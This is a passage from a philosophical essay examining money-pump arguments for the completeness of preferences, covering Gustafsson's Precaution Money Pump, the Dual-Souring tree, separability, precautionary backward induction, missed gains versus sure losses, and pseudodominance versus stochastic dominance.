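In that tree the agent may miss a gain. In what Gustafsson calls the Precaution Money Pump, it must pay a fee. The agent starts with A, and a dealer makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. pay $1 and keep A (A−)
2. pay $2 and keep A (A−−)
3. swap A for B
4. swap A for B and pay $1 (B−)

An agent that declines all four offers keeps A and pays nothing. The table works backwards from the last offer.

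| Offer | Result of accepting | Where declining could lead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | B− (3, 9) | A (10, 4) | neither choice is irrational |
| 3 | B (4, 10) | A or B− | must accept |
| 2 | A−− (8, 2) | B | neither choice is irrational |
| 1 | A− (9, 3) | A−− or B | must accept |

The reasoning about offers 3 and 4 is the same as in the three-choice tree. At offer 2, the agent knows that declining would lead to B. It has a gap between B and A−−, so it might accept or decline. Declining offer 1 could therefore lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, or to B, which the agent doesn't prefer to A−. Precaution makes it accept offer 1, so it pays a dollar for something it could have kept by declining all four offers.

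The pump depends on the $2 offer, even though the agent never accepts it. Without that offer, declining offer 1 could lead only to B, and the agent would be free to decline. The remaining three offers lead to the same outcomes as the three-choice tree, except that the agent starts with A and pays a dollar instead of starting with A− and failing to gain a dollar.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out a similar relationship between two trees for agents with cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz had earlier described a tree in which such an agent plans ahead and misses a sure bonus. The Upfront Money Pump, which the dean used on the professor, replaces the bonus for refusing the last trade with a cost for accepting the first. (Whether missing a dollar is as bad as paying one is a separate question.)

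Gustafsson adds that a dealer could extract a large sum by adding earlier offers to the Precaution Money Pump, provided that the agent's preferential gaps persist despite small differences in money. In the running example, the dealer could begin with four offers, each costing $1 more than its counterpart above: A for $2, A for $3, B for $1 and B for $2. The agent knows that if it declines all four, it will face the original pump and end up with A−.

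- It has a gap between B for $2 (2, 8) and A− (9, 3), so it might accept or decline the last of the new offers.
- B for $1 (3, 9) beats B for $2, and A− doesn't beat B for $1. The agent would therefore accept B for $1.
- It has a gap between A for $3 (7, 1) and B for $1, so it might take either.
- A for $2 (8, 2) beats A for $3, and B for $1 doesn't beat A for $2. The agent pays $2 at the very first offer.

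Each further block of four offers raises the price by a dollar. With a thousand blocks, the agent would pay $1,000 at the start, as long as every dollar lowers both of its scores by 1.

### The Dual-Souring tree

Hammond, an economist, found a shorter tree in which precaution doesn't protect the agent. Gustafsson calls it the Dual-Souring Money Pump.

```
node 1 -- up ------> node 2: A− (9, 3)  or  B  (4, 10)
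   |
   +----- down ----> node 3: A  (10, 4) or  B− (3, 9)
```

If the agent goes up, it might end with A− when it could have gone down and taken A. If it goes down, it might end with B− when it could have gone up and taken B. Either direction can lead to an outcome worse than one available in the other, so precaution doesn't rule out either. Whichever way the agent goes, it has a gap between its options at the second choice. If it tosses a fair coin at each choice, it has a one in two chance of ending with A− or B−, and so of forgoing a gain.

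The tree is still a poor way to make money from the agent. An agent that starts with A pays for what it already had only if it ends with A−. If it ends with B or B−, the dealer has given up B in exchange for A, plus a dollar if the agent ends with B−, and this may not benefit the dealer. The agent is no worse off than when it started, because it doesn't prefer A to B or to B−. In the Precaution Money Pump, by contrast, the dealer is sure to get the dollar and gives up nothing for it.

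### What the forcing pump assumes

*There are no coherence theorems* stresses that a money-pump argument isn't a theorem. Its conclusion holds only if some substantive assumptions are true, and the post argues that at least one crucial assumption is probably false. Gustafsson lists what his argument for completeness needs. In plain terms:

- The agent has a gap that survives a small fee on either option. This follows from his stipulation about what counts as a gap, together with the assumption that gaps are symmetrical in this respect.
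- The agent uses backward induction, at least at nodes it can reach without an irrational choice.
- Decision-tree separability is true, so options that the agent can no longer reach don't affect what it may rationally choose.
- Precaution is a requirement of rationality. One can assume this directly or derive it from the principles behind the single-souring verdict.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
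- If some possible series of offers would make an otherwise rational agent do that because of its preferences, then those preferences are irrational, even if no dealer ever turns up. The Precaution Money Pump is one such possible series.

### Does the agent have to trust itself after a mistake?

The second assumption requires only that the agent trust itself at nodes it can reach without an irrational choice. After a mistake, the agent might doubt itself or, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz note, might have started a bad habit.

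In the single-souring pump, a short argument is enough to show this, because the recommended choice ends the series. In the Precaution Money Pump, declining offer 2 isn't irrational by backward induction and leads to offer 3, so Gustafsson gives a longer proof in three steps:

1. Suppose the agent could reach all four offers without an irrational choice. It would then trust itself at offer 4, where it might end up with A or B−. Precaution would make it irrational to decline offer 3, so the agent couldn't reach offer 4 without an irrational choice after all.
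2. Suppose it could still reach offers 2 and 3 without one. By step 1, declining offer 3 would be irrational, so the agent would take B there. At offer 2 it might then take A−− or go on to B. Precaution would make it irrational to decline offer 1, which again contradicts the supposition.
3. Suppose it could reach offer 2 but no further. Declining offer 2 would then be irrational, so the agent would pay $2 there. It prefers to pay $1, so declining offer 1 would be irrational, and the supposition fails once more.

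The agent therefore can't reach even the second offer without choosing irrationally, and it must accept the first. None of the steps addresses how the agent would behave after a mistake.

*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) uses the same weak assumption against a different kind of agent. An ambiguity-averse agent would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn that is half red than from one with an unknown mix, and it also prefers the half-red urn when it bets against red. The paper's agents have complete preferences, so the money pump argument for completeness doesn't apply to them.

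The first stage of the argument shows that, for some options X and Y, the agent prefers X to Y now but will find Y at least as good as X once it learns the answer to a certain question, whatever the answer is. In the second stage, the agent holds X minus a small fee. It knows that it will swap this for Y once it hears the answer. Because it currently prefers what it holds to Y, it pays a second small fee to avoid hearing the answer and being offered the swap, although it could have kept what it had by refusing every offer.

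Every recommended choice in this tree ends the series, so a short argument about trust is enough, as in the single-souring pump. The agent also has a strict preference at every node, so Elga and Gustafsson don't need a precautionary rule. The completeness pump requires such a rule, which makes it easier to resist, even for someone who accepts both arguments' shared assumptions about backward induction. The paper also cites Gustafsson's argument in *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness* as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

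### Symmetry

The pump works only if some version of B with a fee still leaves a gap with A. If any fee on B made the agent prefer A, the agent would keep A at offer 4, so declining offer 3 would be safe. It might then take A or B. Since A is better than both A− and A−−, and B isn't worse than either, the agent would have to decline the first two offers and would pay no fee.

An agent with two evaluations rarely escapes in this way, because if A is ahead on one evaluation and B is ahead on the other, a small enough fee on either option leaves both leads in place. The exception is when options tie on an evaluation. Suppose the agent prefers one option to another only if it scores higher on both evaluations, and let A score (10, 4) and C score (4, 4). The agent has a gap between A and C, and a $1 fee on A doesn't close it. But any fee on C, however small, puts C behind A on both evaluations,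 so the agent prefers A.

This agent seems odd, because A is much better than C on one evaluation and equally good on the other, which most people would consider reason enough to prefer A. To avoid the pump, the agent would also need to have no symmetrical gaps, since a dealer needs only one.

Gustafsson considers a different exception, a person who can't compare existing with never existing. There may be no slightly worse version of never existing. He replies that we can set such cases aside by applying the axioms only to outcomes the agent might face in some decision. So challenging symmetry seems to me less promising than challenging separability or precaution.

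### Separability

Taking B− at offer 4 isn't irrational, because the agent doesn't prefer A to B−. But the agent turned down B one step earlier, and it does prefer B to B−. If having turned down B gave the agent a reason not to take B−, it would keep A at offer 4, and the pump would fail just as it does without symmetry. The agent would need to consider a lost option at only one node.

*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog post, rejects separability outright. It argues that in some decision problems an agent succeeds only if it also cares about branches it can no longer reach. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that having turned down B is a reason to avoid B− here, where B− is no worse than the only alternative left. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* similarly questions why, in the pump for cyclic preferences, an agent that can see the whole decision tree should choose as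 if it had no memory.

In an online reply to a proposal of this kind, Gustafsson says that an agent that remembers giving up A still has no reason to rule out A− once A is gone. He also says that the pump assumes separability, which he defends with a separate argument. Someone who rejects that argument can therefore accept every step of the backward reasoning and still deny that the agent must pay.

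### Precaution

One can also keep separability and reject the precautionary rule. Suppose that at offer 3 the agent is 99 percent sure that it would keep A at offer 4. If it averages the possible results, declining scores 9.93 on the first evaluation and 4.05 on the second, while B scores 4 and 10. The agent then has a gap between declining and B, just as it has between A and B. Yet the precautionary rule forbids it to decline, because there is a 1 percent chance that it would take B− at offer 4.

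*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes averaging on each of a set of utility functions as the dominant tradition for incomplete preferences. But the paper favours giving up independence, an axiom that such averaging satisfies, so a critic of precaution can't treat the averages as beyond dispute.

If they are right, the agent doesn't have to pay. Suppose it expects to toss a fair coin at every gap. Declining offer 1 then scores 6.625 and 5.125, and paying the dollar scores 9 and 3. Neither option is higher on both scores, so the agent may do either. If it does toss a coin at each offer, it has a three in four chance of paying $1 or $2 to keep A. It has also given up precaution, the rule that kept it out of the single-souring pump.

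The strict-improvement rule does better here than either kind of foresight. The dealer never offers anything the agent prefers to A, so an agent following the rule declines all four offers and keeps A for free. The rule still misses the extra dollar in the single-sweetening tree. Completing the preferences would also work. An agent that ranked every version of A above every version of B would keep A, and one with the opposite ranking would take B at offer 3.

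The agent can also avoid the fee by following *self-regulation*, a rule that Gustafsson discusses in connection with cyclic preferences and attributes to the philosopher Ahmed. Under this rule, the agent avoids, where it can, any option that might lead to an outcome it wouldn't have picked from a menu of everything available. Suppose the agent applies the rule afresh at each node. It declines the first two offers because it would never pick A− or A−− from a menu that included A. It accepts offer 3 because declining might lead to B−, which it would never pick from a menu that included B. It ends up with B and pays nothing.

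Gustafsson objects that self-regulation doesn't affect the argument for backward induction, and he says this objection applies to all the trees his case relies on. At offer 2, the agent knows that if it declines, it will take B at offer 3 and so won't end up with A. It is in effect choosing between A−− and B, and its preferences don't rule out A−−.

The objection is stronger against the professor than against an agent with gaps in its preferences. Under self-regulation, the professor would refuse to pay the dean $20, even though he expects to end up with the associate post, which he likes less than the full professorship minus $20. The agent with gaps never has to go against a preference in this way, because it doesn't prefer A− or A−− to B.

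Separability doesn't settle the question either, because the agent can still reach A from offer 2. Gustafsson also needs the claim that an outcome the agent could reach, but predicts it won't, has no bearing on what it may choose now. Someone who denies this can keep both separability and foresight in the Precaution Money Pump. The Dual-Souring tree is harder for them, because either choice at node 1 might lead to an outcome the agent wouldn't have picked from the full menu, and self-regulation doesn't determine which to take.

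## Is a missed gain as serious a defect as a sure loss?

In the Precaution Money Pump, the agent pays a dollar to keep A. In the three-choice tree, it may miss a dollar it could have gained. We can turn the loss into a missed gain by changing only what the agent has at the start, even though losing a dollar sounds worse than failing to gain one. The following comparison does not come from a source, so it is worth checking.

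Suppose one agent starts the pump with A and $100. A second agent has the same preferences and makes the same series of choices among the same final outcomes, but starts with A and $99.

| Final outcome | For the agent that started with $100 | For the agent that started with $99 |
|---|---|---|
| A and $99 (first choice) | pays $1 | keeps what it had |
| A and $98 (second choice) | pays $2 | pays $1 |
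| B and $100 (third choice) | swaps A for B | swaps A for B and gains $1 |
| B and $99 (fourth choice) | swaps A for B and pays $1 | swaps A for B |
| A and $100 (if it declines all of these) | keeps what it had | gains $1 |

Precautionary backward induction considers only where each option could lead, so it requires both agents to take A and $99 at the first choice. This makes the first agent lose $1 and the second miss a $1 gain. The amounts also match in the version of the pump with a thousand blocks of offers, where an agent that started with $1,000 less would miss a $1,000 gain instead of paying $1,000.

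Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about. If an agent cares about having had $100 earlier, then losing a dollar and failing to gain one lead to different final outcomes, and the agent might mind the loss more. If it doesn't care, the two cases differ only in its past. Someone who accepts decision-tree separability will find it hard to explain why an earlier bank balance should affect a choice.

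### Three standards for a bad result

Gustafsson's main standard does distinguish the two agents. Under his *Principle of Unexploitability*, an agent that knows its decision tree must not follow a plan that leads to X− if all of the following hold:

- X− is a souring of X, and the agent prefers X to X−.
- Exactly one available plan amounts to walking away from all of an exploiter's offers.
- That plan leads to X.

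The agent with $100 violates this principle, because it could have walked away with A and $100. The agent with $99 doesn't, because walking away leaves it with A and $99.

The Irrationality of Single Sourings, which Gustafsson uses to derive precaution, has no such condition about walking away. Suppose an agent starts with B, turns down a free swap for A, and then pays a dollar to swap B for A. It has missed out on a dollar, because it could have had A for free, but it hasn't paid for something it already had, and it doesn't prefer B to what it ends up with. Gustafsson notes that his principle makes these choices irrational even though the agent would have kept B by walking away. So he already accepts that missing a gain is sometimes irrational.

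*Normal-Form Consequentialism*, a standard from the economist Hammond, covers missed gains more generally. It requires an agent to follow a plan if and only if the agent would choose that plan's result when choosing directly among the results of all available plans. Neither agent in the pump would choose A and $99 from a menu that included A and $100, so both violate the standard.

| What the agent does | Unexploitability | Single Sourings | Normal-Form Consequentialism |
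|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with A, swaps it for B, then takes A− | violated | violated | violated |
| Starts with B, turns down A, then takes A− | not violated | violated | violated |
| Starts with A and pays $1 in the Precaution Money Pump | violated | does not apply | violated |
| Starts with A− and keeps it in the same tree | not violated | does not apply | violated |

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, presents a related standard in terms of regret. It concerns results that come from a mistake the agent should have recognised beforehand, not from bad luck. One of his examples, from the statistician Savage, is a man who is tempted to add a $93.85 radio to a $2,134.56 car because the extra cost seems trifling. He then realises he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car. Nobody was exploiting him, but he was about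 to choose something worse than he could have had.

Hammond's framework doesn't allow preference gaps. He counts an agent as indifferent between two options whenever neither would be regrettable in a choice between just those two. The agent with two evaluations would therefore be indifferent between A and B, and between B and A−, while preferring A to A−. These preferences aren't transitive, and Hammond proves that an agent needs transitive preferences to avoid predictably regrettable results in every finite tree. His theorem therefore implies that an agent with gaps like these can't avoid such results in every finite tree, even though his definitions assume completeness.

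Normal-Form Consequentialism may be too strong to measure missed gains. In the single-souring pump, the foresighted agent is not permitted to plan to swap A for B and keep B, although it could choose B from a menu of A, B and A−. If Normal-Form Consequentialism requires every plan with an acceptable result to remain permissible, the agent violates it by refusing the first trade, even though it forgoes no gain.

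In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), the philosopher Katie Steele also criticises Hammond's earlier arguments. She replaces them with one in the style of a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but notes that some people deny that such losses matter. In a tree without chance, A and $99 is certain to be worse than A and $100, whichever the agent had at the start, so replacing a disappointing result with a guaranteed loss may not make the charge more serious.

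### If every missed gain were irrational

Gustafsson considers the suggestion that choosing X− when one could have had X is enough to show irrationality. He rejects this because it would make clearly rational preferences irrational in some cases with infinitely many trades. A simpler example of the same problem is an agent that can have any whole number of dollars it names. Whatever number it names, it could have had more, but nothing is wrong with its preferences.

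This seems a better reason to restrict the suggestion to finite trees than to abandon it. In a finite tree without chance, an agent with complete and transitive preferences that uses backward induction never forgoes a gain, so such agents would meet the restricted standard.

It would be very damaging to agents with preference gaps, however. Consider the Dual-Souring tree, where going up leads to a choice between A− and B, and going down leads to a choice between A and B−. Suppose that there is nothing wrong with the agent's preferences or beliefs, and that it is always irrational to forgo a gain in a finite tree. We can then adapt Gustafsson's derivation of precaution:

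1. If the agent goes up and takes A−, it forgoes a gain, because it could have gone down and taken A. This series of choices is therefore irrational.
2. By Rational Decomposition, at least one of the two choices is irrational. By decision-tree separability, it can't be the second, because the agent has a gap between A− and B. Going up is therefore irrational.
3. By Future-Choice Independence, going up is irrational even if the agent then takes B.
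4. The same reasoning applies to going down, since the agent might take B− when it could have had B.

Both options at the first node would be irrational, so the agent would have to act irrationally. Its preferences would then be irrational under Gustafsson's *Principle of Preferential Invulnerability*, which says that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation. This argument for completeness needs neither an exploiter nor backward induction. Gustafsson remarks that money pumps would be much easier to construct if a missed gain were enough.

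So anyone who defends preference gaps while accepting these principles has to deny that forgoing a gain is always irrational, even in a short tree. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) offers a possible basis for this by suggesting that rationality is a local requirement on actions, not a global one. On this view, an agent that goes up and takes A− may have made two defensible choices, and we needn't also ask whether the series as a whole was rational. But this reply also weakens the case for refusing the first trade in the single-souring pump, because Gustafsson derives that verdict from the irrationality of accepting both trades.

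Preferential Invulnerability also makes it matter whether a missed gain is *forced* or merely *permitted*. In the three-choice tree, missing the dollar is merely permitted, so if forgoing a gain were irrational, the agent would just have to enter and take B. In the relabelled pump, the precautionary rule requires the agent to take A and $99, so it can't follow the rule without forgoing a gain, and either the rule or its preferences would have to be at fault.

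### Two ideas of doing well by one's preferences

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, denies that the core requirements of standard decision theory are general requirements of instrumental rationality, which is roughly a matter of pursuing one's ends effectively. In a 2020 article, she argues that money-pump arguments break down if they rely on both backward induction and Normal-Form Consequentialism. As Gustafsson presents her argument, each depends on a different idea of what the agent's ends are:

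- Under *Open Prospects*, the agent's end at any time is to bring about whatever it then prefers among the prospects still open to it. This supports backward induction.
- Under *Initial Prospects*, the agent's ends come from its preferences over the prospects that were open at the start. This supports Normal-Form Consequentialism.

Open Prospects and Initial Prospects can conflict when an agent violates *independence*, the axiom that, roughly, if two options share a chance of some result, that chance shouldn't affect which option the agent prefers. Suppose an agent prefers a certain $1 million to a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, but prefers a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Many people have these preferences. The agent enters a lottery with an 89 percent chance of nothing and an 11 percent chance of choosing between the certain $1 million and the 10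 in 11 chance of $5 million. At the start, it prefers to plan on gambling, but if it gets to choose, it prefers the certain million. Under Open Prospects it should then take the million, and under Initial Prospects it should gamble.

Thoma concludes that we can't simply adopt both standards. Gustafsson is unconvinced. He thinks an agent is irrational if its preferences force it to violate one of two plausible standards, and the money-pump argument was supposed to show that irrationality. He adds that the standards never conflict for agents that conform to expected utility theory, so relying on both seems unproblematic.

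His reply works less well against an agent with gaps in its preferences. If the agent's preferences are transitive and the tree is finite and without chance, there is at least one outcome that no other available outcome beats, for the same reason as in the proof for short trees. The agent's options only shrink as it moves through the tree, so nothing available later beats that outcome. The agent can therefore follow a plan to it without passing up anything it prefers.

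In the Precaution Money Pump, A is such an outcome. An agent that declines all four offers does well by its initial preferences and never gives up an open prospect that it prefers to A. So its preferences don't force it to violate either standard, provided that Open Prospects requires only choosing something no open prospect beats. Precaution prevents the agent from reaching A.

This fits a distinction that Steele discusses in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, where she defends an interpretation of an argument by Seidenfeld that separates theories that give up independence from theories that give up a complete or transitive ordering. In her view, the critical issue is how to model future choices between "indifferent" branches of a decision tree. The last choice in the pump, between A and B−, raises the same question for an agent with gaps in its preferences. If the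 agent can count on choosing A, it has no reason to take B at the third offer. If it must allow that it might choose either, it pays as a precaution. Gustafsson credits Seidenfeld and Rabinowicz with raising the possibility that an agent is certain to follow a rule for breaking such ties.

A good plan may still fail to guide the agent once it has started. Bermúdez (2010) argues that the perspective from which sticking to a plan seems compelling is not one from which the plan can guide action. The agent may see at the start that declining every offer leads to A, but at the last offer it still has no preference for A over B−.

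### Where does the fault lie?

Choosing to pass up a gain isn't always a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who wants to save for retirement but, whenever a chance to save approaches, prefers to spend the money on one more indulgence. Suppose her employer offers either $100 paid into a locked pension or $110 in cash, which she could put into the pension herself. If she foresees that she would spend the cash, it is sensible for her to take the $100, even though she misses out on $10.

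Now suppose that she is already due to receive the $110 in cash, and pays $10 to have $100 go directly into the pension. The $10 is now a loss rather than a missed gain, but her choice seems just as sensible. In both cases, we would blame her later spending, or the change in her preferences that causes it.

The agent in the Precaution Money Pump also makes a sensible first choice, given what it expects to do later, but it doesn't expect to give in to temptation. Its preferences stay the same throughout, and precaution permits or requires each later choice it expects to make. If something is wrong, it must be the agent's preferences, its rule for choosing, or its inability to bind its later self.

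Some philosophers, including Seidenfeld, favour the last explanation. They object that the agent can't make its later self carry out the plan that leads to the original holding, so the plan isn't available in the relevant sense. Gustafsson answers this objection for cyclic preferences, like those of the professor with the three contracts. He grants that the first choice seems rational given the professor's preferences, but says that the argument is directed against those preferences. The professor can't secure his original contract for free because his preferences form a cycle.

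An agent with gaps in its preferences can't secure A because it has a gap between A and B−, and because it takes precautions against what it might do when it faces that gap. Changing either would be enough to stop it from paying. An agent with complete and transitive preferences wouldn't pay, and neither would an agent that kept its gaps but followed the strict-improvement rule.

The case for blaming the agent's preferences therefore depends on whether rationality requires precaution. If it does, the agent can't fix the problem by abandoning precaution, and Gustafsson's diagnosis applies to incomplete preferences as well as cyclic ones. Otherwise, the agent can blame the precaution rule for both the sure loss and the missed gain.

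### Does it matter how likely the loss is?

An agent with incomplete preferences may never meet a dealer who offers it the Precaution Money Pump. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant. He bases Preferential Invulnerability on the idea that there is no *rational luck*, so whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on the situation it happens to be in. His argument isn't meant to show that incomplete preferences are likely to have bad effects.

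This makes it harder to explain why a loss should be worse than a missed gain. Gustafsson has set aside how often agents are likely to face such trees, so he can't use one natural explanation, which is that a dealer can profit from the first agent and so has a reason to seek it out, while nobody profits when the second agent misses a dollar. He could still say that both agents' preferences are equally irrational, and that starting with $100 merely exposes this. But then the missed gain adds nothing to the case against their preferences, because the possibility of the loss already shows that they are irrational.

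Others think likelihood matters. Gustafsson mentions the philosopher Pettigrew's objection that an agent may think it will probably never face this kind of exploitation. Etchart suggests that competition between exploiters would bring down the price. Gustafsson replies that competition would reduce each exploiter's profit, but the victims would still lose their money.

If we care about likely losses, missed gains that are merely permitted may matter more than the forced loss. The Precaution Money Pump requires a dealer who designs a series of offers around the agent's preferences. But people often face decisions in stages, and Abraham can end up worse off than if he had stayed at home even though no dealer is involved. The likely loss also depends on how the agent chooses between options when it has a preferential gap. If it always happens to enter the three-choice tree and take B, it never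 misses the dollar.

The gain the agent can miss in that tree is also limited. Suppose it starts with a worse version of A, while the other outcomes stay the same. If it starts with A minus a $5 fee (5, −1), it still has a gap between that and B (4, 10), so it may keep what it has and miss $5. If the fee is $7, it prefers B to what it has, so it enters the tree and takes B. It then forgoes nothing, since it doesn't prefer A to B. In this example, the agent can miss at most $6. To miss $1,000, it would have to face something like the thousand-block pump.

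Under Unexploitability, the size of the loss doesn't matter. In *Instrumental Rationality Revamped*, Andreou (2023) defends an approach under which it can. She distinguishes relational responses to options, such as preferring one to another, from categorial ones, such as judging a result excellent, acceptable or terrible. As Thoma describes Andreou's proposal, an agent that makes a series of choices shouldn't end up in a worse category than it could have, barring unexpected developments. Thoma points out that this departs from many decision theorists' view that all rational requirements apply at a single time.

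Andreou's approach addresses cases like the *self-torturer*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Quinn. A man wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week, he can accept $10,000 to move up one setting, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up. Eventually he is in excruciating pain and would rather be at 0 without the money.

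Andreou (2020), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, observes that the puzzle seems to be that rational choices foreseeably leave the self-torturer worse off than when he started. But under a standard that judges outcomes by category, his starting point has no special importance. If he had begun in severe pain and passed up a series of choices leading to a comfortable life, he would also have ended up in a worse category than he could have. For an agent with incomplete preferences, losing or missing a dollar is unlikely to change the category of the result, but missing $1,000 could be as serious as losing it.

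## What counts as a missed gain when future offers are uncertain?

So far, the agent has known every offer it would get, but the two people in *Why Not Subagents?* don't. They share a pizza and get a few chances to swap it for a randomly chosen one. They trade only when both prefer the new topping, so together they follow the strict-improvement rule.

Some critics think uncertainty about future offers revives the charge that agents with preference gaps refuse profitable trades, even when they plan ahead. Their example is the single-sweetening tree with one change. After the agent swaps A for B, a fair coin flip determines whether the dealer offers A+.

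```
node 1 -- refuse --> keep A                      (10, 4)
   |
 accept: swap A for B
   |
 coin -- tails: no more offers --> keep B        (4, 10)
   |
 heads
   |
node 2 -- refuse --> keep B                      (4, 10)
   |
 accept: swap B for A+
   |
   +---------------> end with A+                 (11, 5)
```

Suppose the agent would accept A+ with probability *p*. Swapping A for B then gives it a 0.5*p* chance of ending up with A+ and otherwise leaves it with B. If the agent averages the possible results, the swap scores 4 + 3.5*p* on the first evaluation and 10 − 2.5*p* on the second. Even if the agent is certain to accept A+, the swap scores only 7.5 on each, while A scores 10 and 4. The agent therefore has a preferential gap between trading and keeping A, so it may keep A.

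When A+ was certain to be offered, precautionary backward induction required the agent to make the first trade. We can extend the rule to uncertain offers by treating the result of each plan as a lottery, though this extension is not from Gustafsson and readers may want to check it. If the second offer comes with probability *r*, the plan of accepting both trades has expected scores of 4 + 7*r* and 10 − 5*r*. This plan beats A on both evaluations only if *r* is greater than 6/7. If the second offer is A− instead, the plan's expected scores are 4 + 5*r* and 10 − 7*r*, and A beats it on both only if *r* is greater than 6/7.

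| Chance of a second offer | If it would be A+ | If it would be A− |
|---|---|---|
| Above 6/7 | must accept the first trade | must refuse the first trade |
| Below 6/7 | may do either | may do either |

When the second offer depends on a coin toss, precaution no longer makes the agent pursue A+ or protects it from A−. In the second case, an agent that chooses by coin toss whenever it has a preferential gap between its options has a one in eight chance of ending up with A−.

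Critics object that an agent that keeps A misses a possible gain. Suppose the agent would accept A+ if offered it. If the coin lands heads, trading gets the agent A+, which it prefers to A. If the coin lands tails, trading gets it B, which it doesn't like less than A. By keeping A, the agent gives up a chance of an extra dollar without avoiding anything it likes less than A.

### Dominance and pseudodominance

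A *state* settles everything that is left to chance, which here means how the coin lands. The two sides are using different standards for comparing options across states:

- One option *statewise dominates* another if the agent likes its outcome at least as much in every state and prefers its outcome in at least one.
- One option *statewise pseudodominates* another if, in every state, the agent either likes its outcome at least as much or has a gap between the two outcomes, and it prefers the option's outcome in at least one state.

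Trading pseudodominates keeping A, because the agent prefers A+ to A on heads and has a preferential gap between B and A on tails. Because of that gap, the agent doesn't like B at least as much as A, so trading doesn't dominate keeping A. Keeping A therefore fails only the pseudodominance standard.

Choosing a dominated option is hard to defend, since the agent could have had something it liked at least as much however the coin landed. But it can make sense to choose a pseudodominated option, because in some states it may be much better in a way the agent cares about. For example, if the coin lands tails, A beats B by 6 points on the first evaluation.

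Suppose someone can't rank a career in accounting against one in music. If she starts in music, there is a 10 percent chance that a firm will later offer her the accounting job with an extra dollar in salary. Starting in music pseudodominates accounting if she would take the offer. But it would be strange to require her to start in music for a small chance of an extra dollar, when she will most likely remain a musician.

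Critics also object that the agent began with preferences between final outcomes, and that we could excuse almost any choice by letting it have any preferences between lotteries. But its preferences between lotteries needn't be arbitrary. In the running example, they follow from the scores and probabilities of the final outcomes. The critics' standard ignores the probabilities, so the result would be the same even if the chance of the second offer were one in a million.

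The agent could have had A+ if it had traded and the coin had landed heads, but that doesn't settle the question either. Someone who doesn't buy a lottery ticket may also miss a prize, and we don't usually call that irrational. The critics can reply that a ticket costs money and usually loses, while trading A for B never leads to anything the agent likes less than A. That is true, but it shows only that trading pseudodominates keeping A, and the dispute is about whether that matters.

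### Why pseudodominance leads in a circle

Defenders of preference gaps have a more general objection to pseudodominance. If an agent had to prefer every option that pseudodominates another, its preferences could form a cycle. Critics have replied that the cycle appears only if one changes which outcome goes with which state between comparisons. Two fixed states are enough to show that this is wrong. Suppose a single coin toss settles the results of all four options:

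| Option | Heads | Tails | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep B | B | B | (4, 10) |
| First gamble | B− | A+ | (7, 7) |
| Keep A | A | A | (10, 4) |
| Second gamble | A− | B+ | (7, 7) |

Each option pseudodominates the one below it, and the last pseudodominates the first:

1. B beats the first gamble on heads, because the agent prefers B to B−. On tails, it has a gap between B and A+.
2. The first gamble beats A on tails, because the agent prefers A+ to A. On heads, it has a gap between B− and A.
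3. A beats the second gamble on heads, because the agent prefers A to A−. On tails, it has a gap between A and B+.
4. The second gamble beats B on tails, because the agent prefers B+ to B. On heads, it has a gap between A− and B.

The agent would have to have cyclic preferences, preferring B to the first gamble, the first gamble to A, A to the second gamble, and the second gamble to B. Heads and tails mean the same thing throughout. Averaging produces no cycle, because the agent is then indifferent between the two gambles and has a preferential gap between each gamble and both A and B.

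Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject the same principle using three gambles over three equally likely states. The first gives A+, B or A, depending on the state. The second gives A, A+ or B, and the third gives B, A or A+. Each pseudodominates the next, and the third pseudodominates the first, although all three offer the same chances of the same outcomes. By reordering the offers, as the dean did with the professor, a dealer could make an agent that followed the principle lose a dollar, even though the principle was meant to stop the agent from missing one.

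A critic could instead blame the gaps in the agent's preferences. If those preferences were complete, pseudodominance would be the same as ordinary dominance, and there would be no cycle. But this supports completeness only if we have a reason to accept the pseudodominance principle for agents with gaps. The principle's appeal seems to come from treating a gap as a tie, so that states with a gap drop out of the comparison. Francis and Gustafsson argue that this is a mistake, because the agent's reasons remain even when they don't settle which option to prefer. Someone who can't rank being a lawyer against being a poet still has a financial reason to choose law and a reason of fulfilment to choose poetry.

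Gustafsson argues elsewhere that gaps are irrational, but in their paper he and Francis argue only that if gaps are permissible, the pseudodominance principle is false.

Pseudodominance also fails to capture some missed gains. Suppose one gamble pays A on heads and B on tails, and another pays B+ on heads and A+ on tails. The agent has a gap between the outcomes in both states, so neither gamble pseudodominates the other. But the second gamble gives the agent the same chances of A and B, plus an extra dollar either way. The first gamble averages (7, 7), and the second averages (8, 8).

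Under *stochastic dominance*, the agent must prefer the second gamble. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to result in something the agent likes at least as much, and for some outcome it is more likely to. The states in which the outcomes occur don't matter. Francis and Gustafsson argue for its verdict in this case as follows:

1. The agent should be indifferent between getting A on heads and B on tails, and getting B on heads and A on tails.
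2. It should prefer B+ on heads and A+ on tails to B on heads and A on tails, since the former is better in both states.
3. By transitivity, it should prefer B+ on heads and A+ on tails to A on heads and B on tails.

Someone who doubts stochastic dominance will probably doubt the first step. The paper supports it with a third outcome that is worse than both in every way. If the two outcomes are eating an apple and eating an orange, the third could be eating poison. There is no gap between apple and poison or between orange and poison, so for either pair it shouldn't matter which outcome goes with heads and which with tails. The paper then uses transitivity, and the principle that one can ignore states in which two gambles have the same outcome, to show that it shouldn't matter for apple and orange either.

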